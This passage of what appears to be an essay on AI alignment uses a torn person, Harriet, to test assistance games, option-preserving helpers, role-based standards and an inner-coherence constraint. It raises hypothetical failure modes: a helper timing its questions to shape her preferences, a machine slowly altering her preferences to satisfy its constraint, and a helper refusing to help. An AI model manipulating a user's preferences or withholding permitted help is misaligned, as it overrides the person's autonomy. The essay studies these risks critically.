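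This is a clear improvement on assuming that Harriet always has a preference. It also suits the goal of ruling out disaster, because the robot could learn that she prefers everything to X without learning how she ranks A and C. But Benavoli and colleagues prove their results for idealised players. A real person may say that she can't choose because her parts disagree, because she is tired, or because she doesn't want to tell a robot.

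Researchers have also extended assistance games to several humans, so perhaps the robot could treat ambition and attachment as two people. But it would see only Harriet's choices, not separate choices from each part, so it would have to guess which part was behind each one. It would also still need to decide how much weight to give each part. The Future of Life Institute slides cite a result by Critch, Russell and Desai for people who disagree about the future, in which the weights shift towards whoever predicts it correctly. If ambition expects the new restaurant to succeed and attachment expects it to close within a year, both might accept this arrangement, because each expects to gain from it. They would still have to agree on the starting weights.

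### Which Harriet answers?

When a helper asks Harriet what she wants, it doesn't matter which part of her answers if the question is about X. But her answer about the lease may depend on the hour, and an hour may be long enough to do something permanent. In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, Dai imagines the conscious "slave" switching on an altruistic AI before the hidden "master" can take away the slave's altruism. The ambitious part of Harriet could similarly order a machine to sign a ten-year lease the evening after a good review. She might change her mind by breakfast, but the machine could already have signed the lease.

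A helper can also influence her answer by choosing when to ask. *Models of preferences in distant situations* warns that an AI could decide how a person gets into the situation where she forms her preferences, and so determine which preferences it will later satisfy. The post also describes a problem with relying on her present preferences about that situation, because she may later resent being bound by her past self's wishes.

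The helper could ask Harriet the same question on ten days picked at random. If she says no every time, it should treat the matter as settled. If she says yes six times and no four times, it should do nothing that she couldn't undo. This would also keep her career from being decided by how she feels after one good review. But it works only if each part of her sometimes answers. If her attachment shows only in how badly she sleeps, all ten spoken answers could come from her ambition.

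### Keeping options open

In *If We Succeed*, Russell says a robot in an assistance game will generally leave alone any feature of the world whose value to people it doesn't know. Even if it knows nothing about someone's preferences, it will take "empowering" actions, which give that person more choices. For example, it could teach Harriet bookkeeping, which would be useful in a restaurant or a café. It could also suggest that she rent a kitchen for six months before buying one.

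Reversible steps are often the best advice for someone who is torn, and they give her new evidence about what she wants. But some options expire while she waits. Suppose she is abroad, an investor will hold his offer open for five years, and her father has two years to live. If she waits three years to decide, the ambitious part of her loses very little, but the part attached to her father loses its last chance to see him.

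A reversible step can also change the person who would have to reverse it. After six months in a busy kitchen, Harriet may not want to go home. She still can, but the trial has strengthened one side of a conflict it was supposed to leave unresolved.

Sometimes a part of her wants fewer options. If she threw her cigarettes overboard, a helper that tried to keep her options open would retrieve them. That would favor her craving, even though the helper would appear neutral. We could tell it to keep only valuable options open, but her parts disagree about whether a cigarette at eleven o'clock is valuable.

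In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, an interview with Robert Wiblin, Russell says that a good machine would sometimes refuse to help, just as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces, because people don't want to lose their abilities and autonomy in the long run. On this view, the helper might keep Harriet away from the gangster, tell her what each life would involve, and then make her choose between A, B and C herself. That seems right for the four lives in the table, though she may need more than a refusal if she has been unable to choose for ten years.

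### A role instead of a ranking

We could instead give the helper a job that doesn't require it to satisfy Harriet's preferences as fully as possible. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticises the view that an AI system should maximally satisfy the preferences of the person it serves, or their combined preferences if it serves several people. A divided person is a problem for both parts of this view. If we treat Harriet as one person, she has no preference between A, B and C for the system to satisfy. If we treat her as several, the system has to combine their preferences, which again requires weights.

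The paper proposes that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. For example, a good careers adviser gives accurate information, doesn't rush her client, and leaves the final decision to them, rather than calculating whether ambition counts one and a half times as much as attachment.

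This approach handles Life F better than any method that looks only at Harriet's parts. Her family are among the people affected, and they would be unlikely to agree to standards that let an assistant arrange a loan from a murderer, so the assistant could refuse without knowing anything about Harriet's ambition.

But the standards may conflict. If Harriet orders the assistant to sign the ten-year lease at midnight, one standard might require it to obey her and another to protect her from decisions she is likely to regret. A bank clerk would probably process the form, while a friend would probably tell her to go to bed. Nobody has much experience of a role that combines clerk, friend and adviser for forty years, so people would have to invent many of the standards. The case for the proposal is philosophical. It gives good reasons to doubt that satisfying preferences is the right goal, but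 it doesn't establish that people could agree on standards for such a role or that a machine could follow them reliably.

### A limit on inner conflict

Kanwal and Tran keep preferences but limit how a machine may affect them. They divide a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of her identity, and abstract values. The machine tries to improve her well-being under five constraints. It must limit conflict between the layers, leave her with a life she will endorse when she looks back on it, avoid changing her preferences too much or too fast, avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate, and keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

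The limit on conflict, which they call *inner coherence*, is the most relevant to Harriet. If *Dₜ* measures how much her layers disagree at time *t*, the machine must keep the total below a tolerance ε:

D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε,

where γ is at most 1 and can give later conflict less weight. Kanwal and Tran give the example of someone who works to support a family, but whose long hours are starting to harm it. A machine could reduce the conflict by helping them change how they earn money. It could help Harriet with her smoking in much the same way, since the craving is a short-term want that conflicts with her longer-term commitments.

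The constraint applies less clearly to the conflict between ambition and attachment. Both are lasting commitments, so they probably belong to the same layer, and the constraint covers only disagreement *between* layers.

Suppose we count them as separate layers anyway, and measure their disagreement by the share of pairs of lives they rank in opposite orders. (Kanwal and Tran suggest such a measure for rankings.) Ambition and attachment rank five of the six pairs among A, B, C and D in opposite orders, so their disagreement is 5/6. If we add this up every month for a year, with γ = 1, the total is 12 × 5/6 = 10. If the tolerance is 8, a machine that does nothing breaks the constraint, although it didn't cause the conflict. We could avoid this by counting only the conflict the machine adds.

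The machine could also get below the limit by changing Harriet. If it talked her into being almost as content with phone calls as with visits, as the therapy would, her parts would disagree about only three pairs, and the yearly total would fall to 6. Kanwal and Tran's limits on influence would stop the machine from doing this quickly, but a slow enough change might get through. The test of whether she endorses her life might not catch it either, because it relies on the preferences she has at the end.

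*Constructive Alignment* contains no experiments. Kanwal and Tran describe their mathematics as a sketch and leave open what the layers are, how to measure disagreement and how much of it to tolerate. They show that one can state the problem mathematically with changing and conflicting preferences, which the usual assistance game doesn't include. To use their formulation, someone would have to decide how much inner conflict Harriet may have, and such conflict isn't always bad for her. A daughter who felt no conflict about missing both her parents' funerals would be more coherent, but hardly anyone would think the machine had helped her.

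Coherence does not protect her from the war either. All her layers would agree that Life X is terrible, so it could easily pass the limit on conflict. The machine would have to exclude X through its estimate of her well-being, which could contain the same kind of error as the railway machine's score for the crash.
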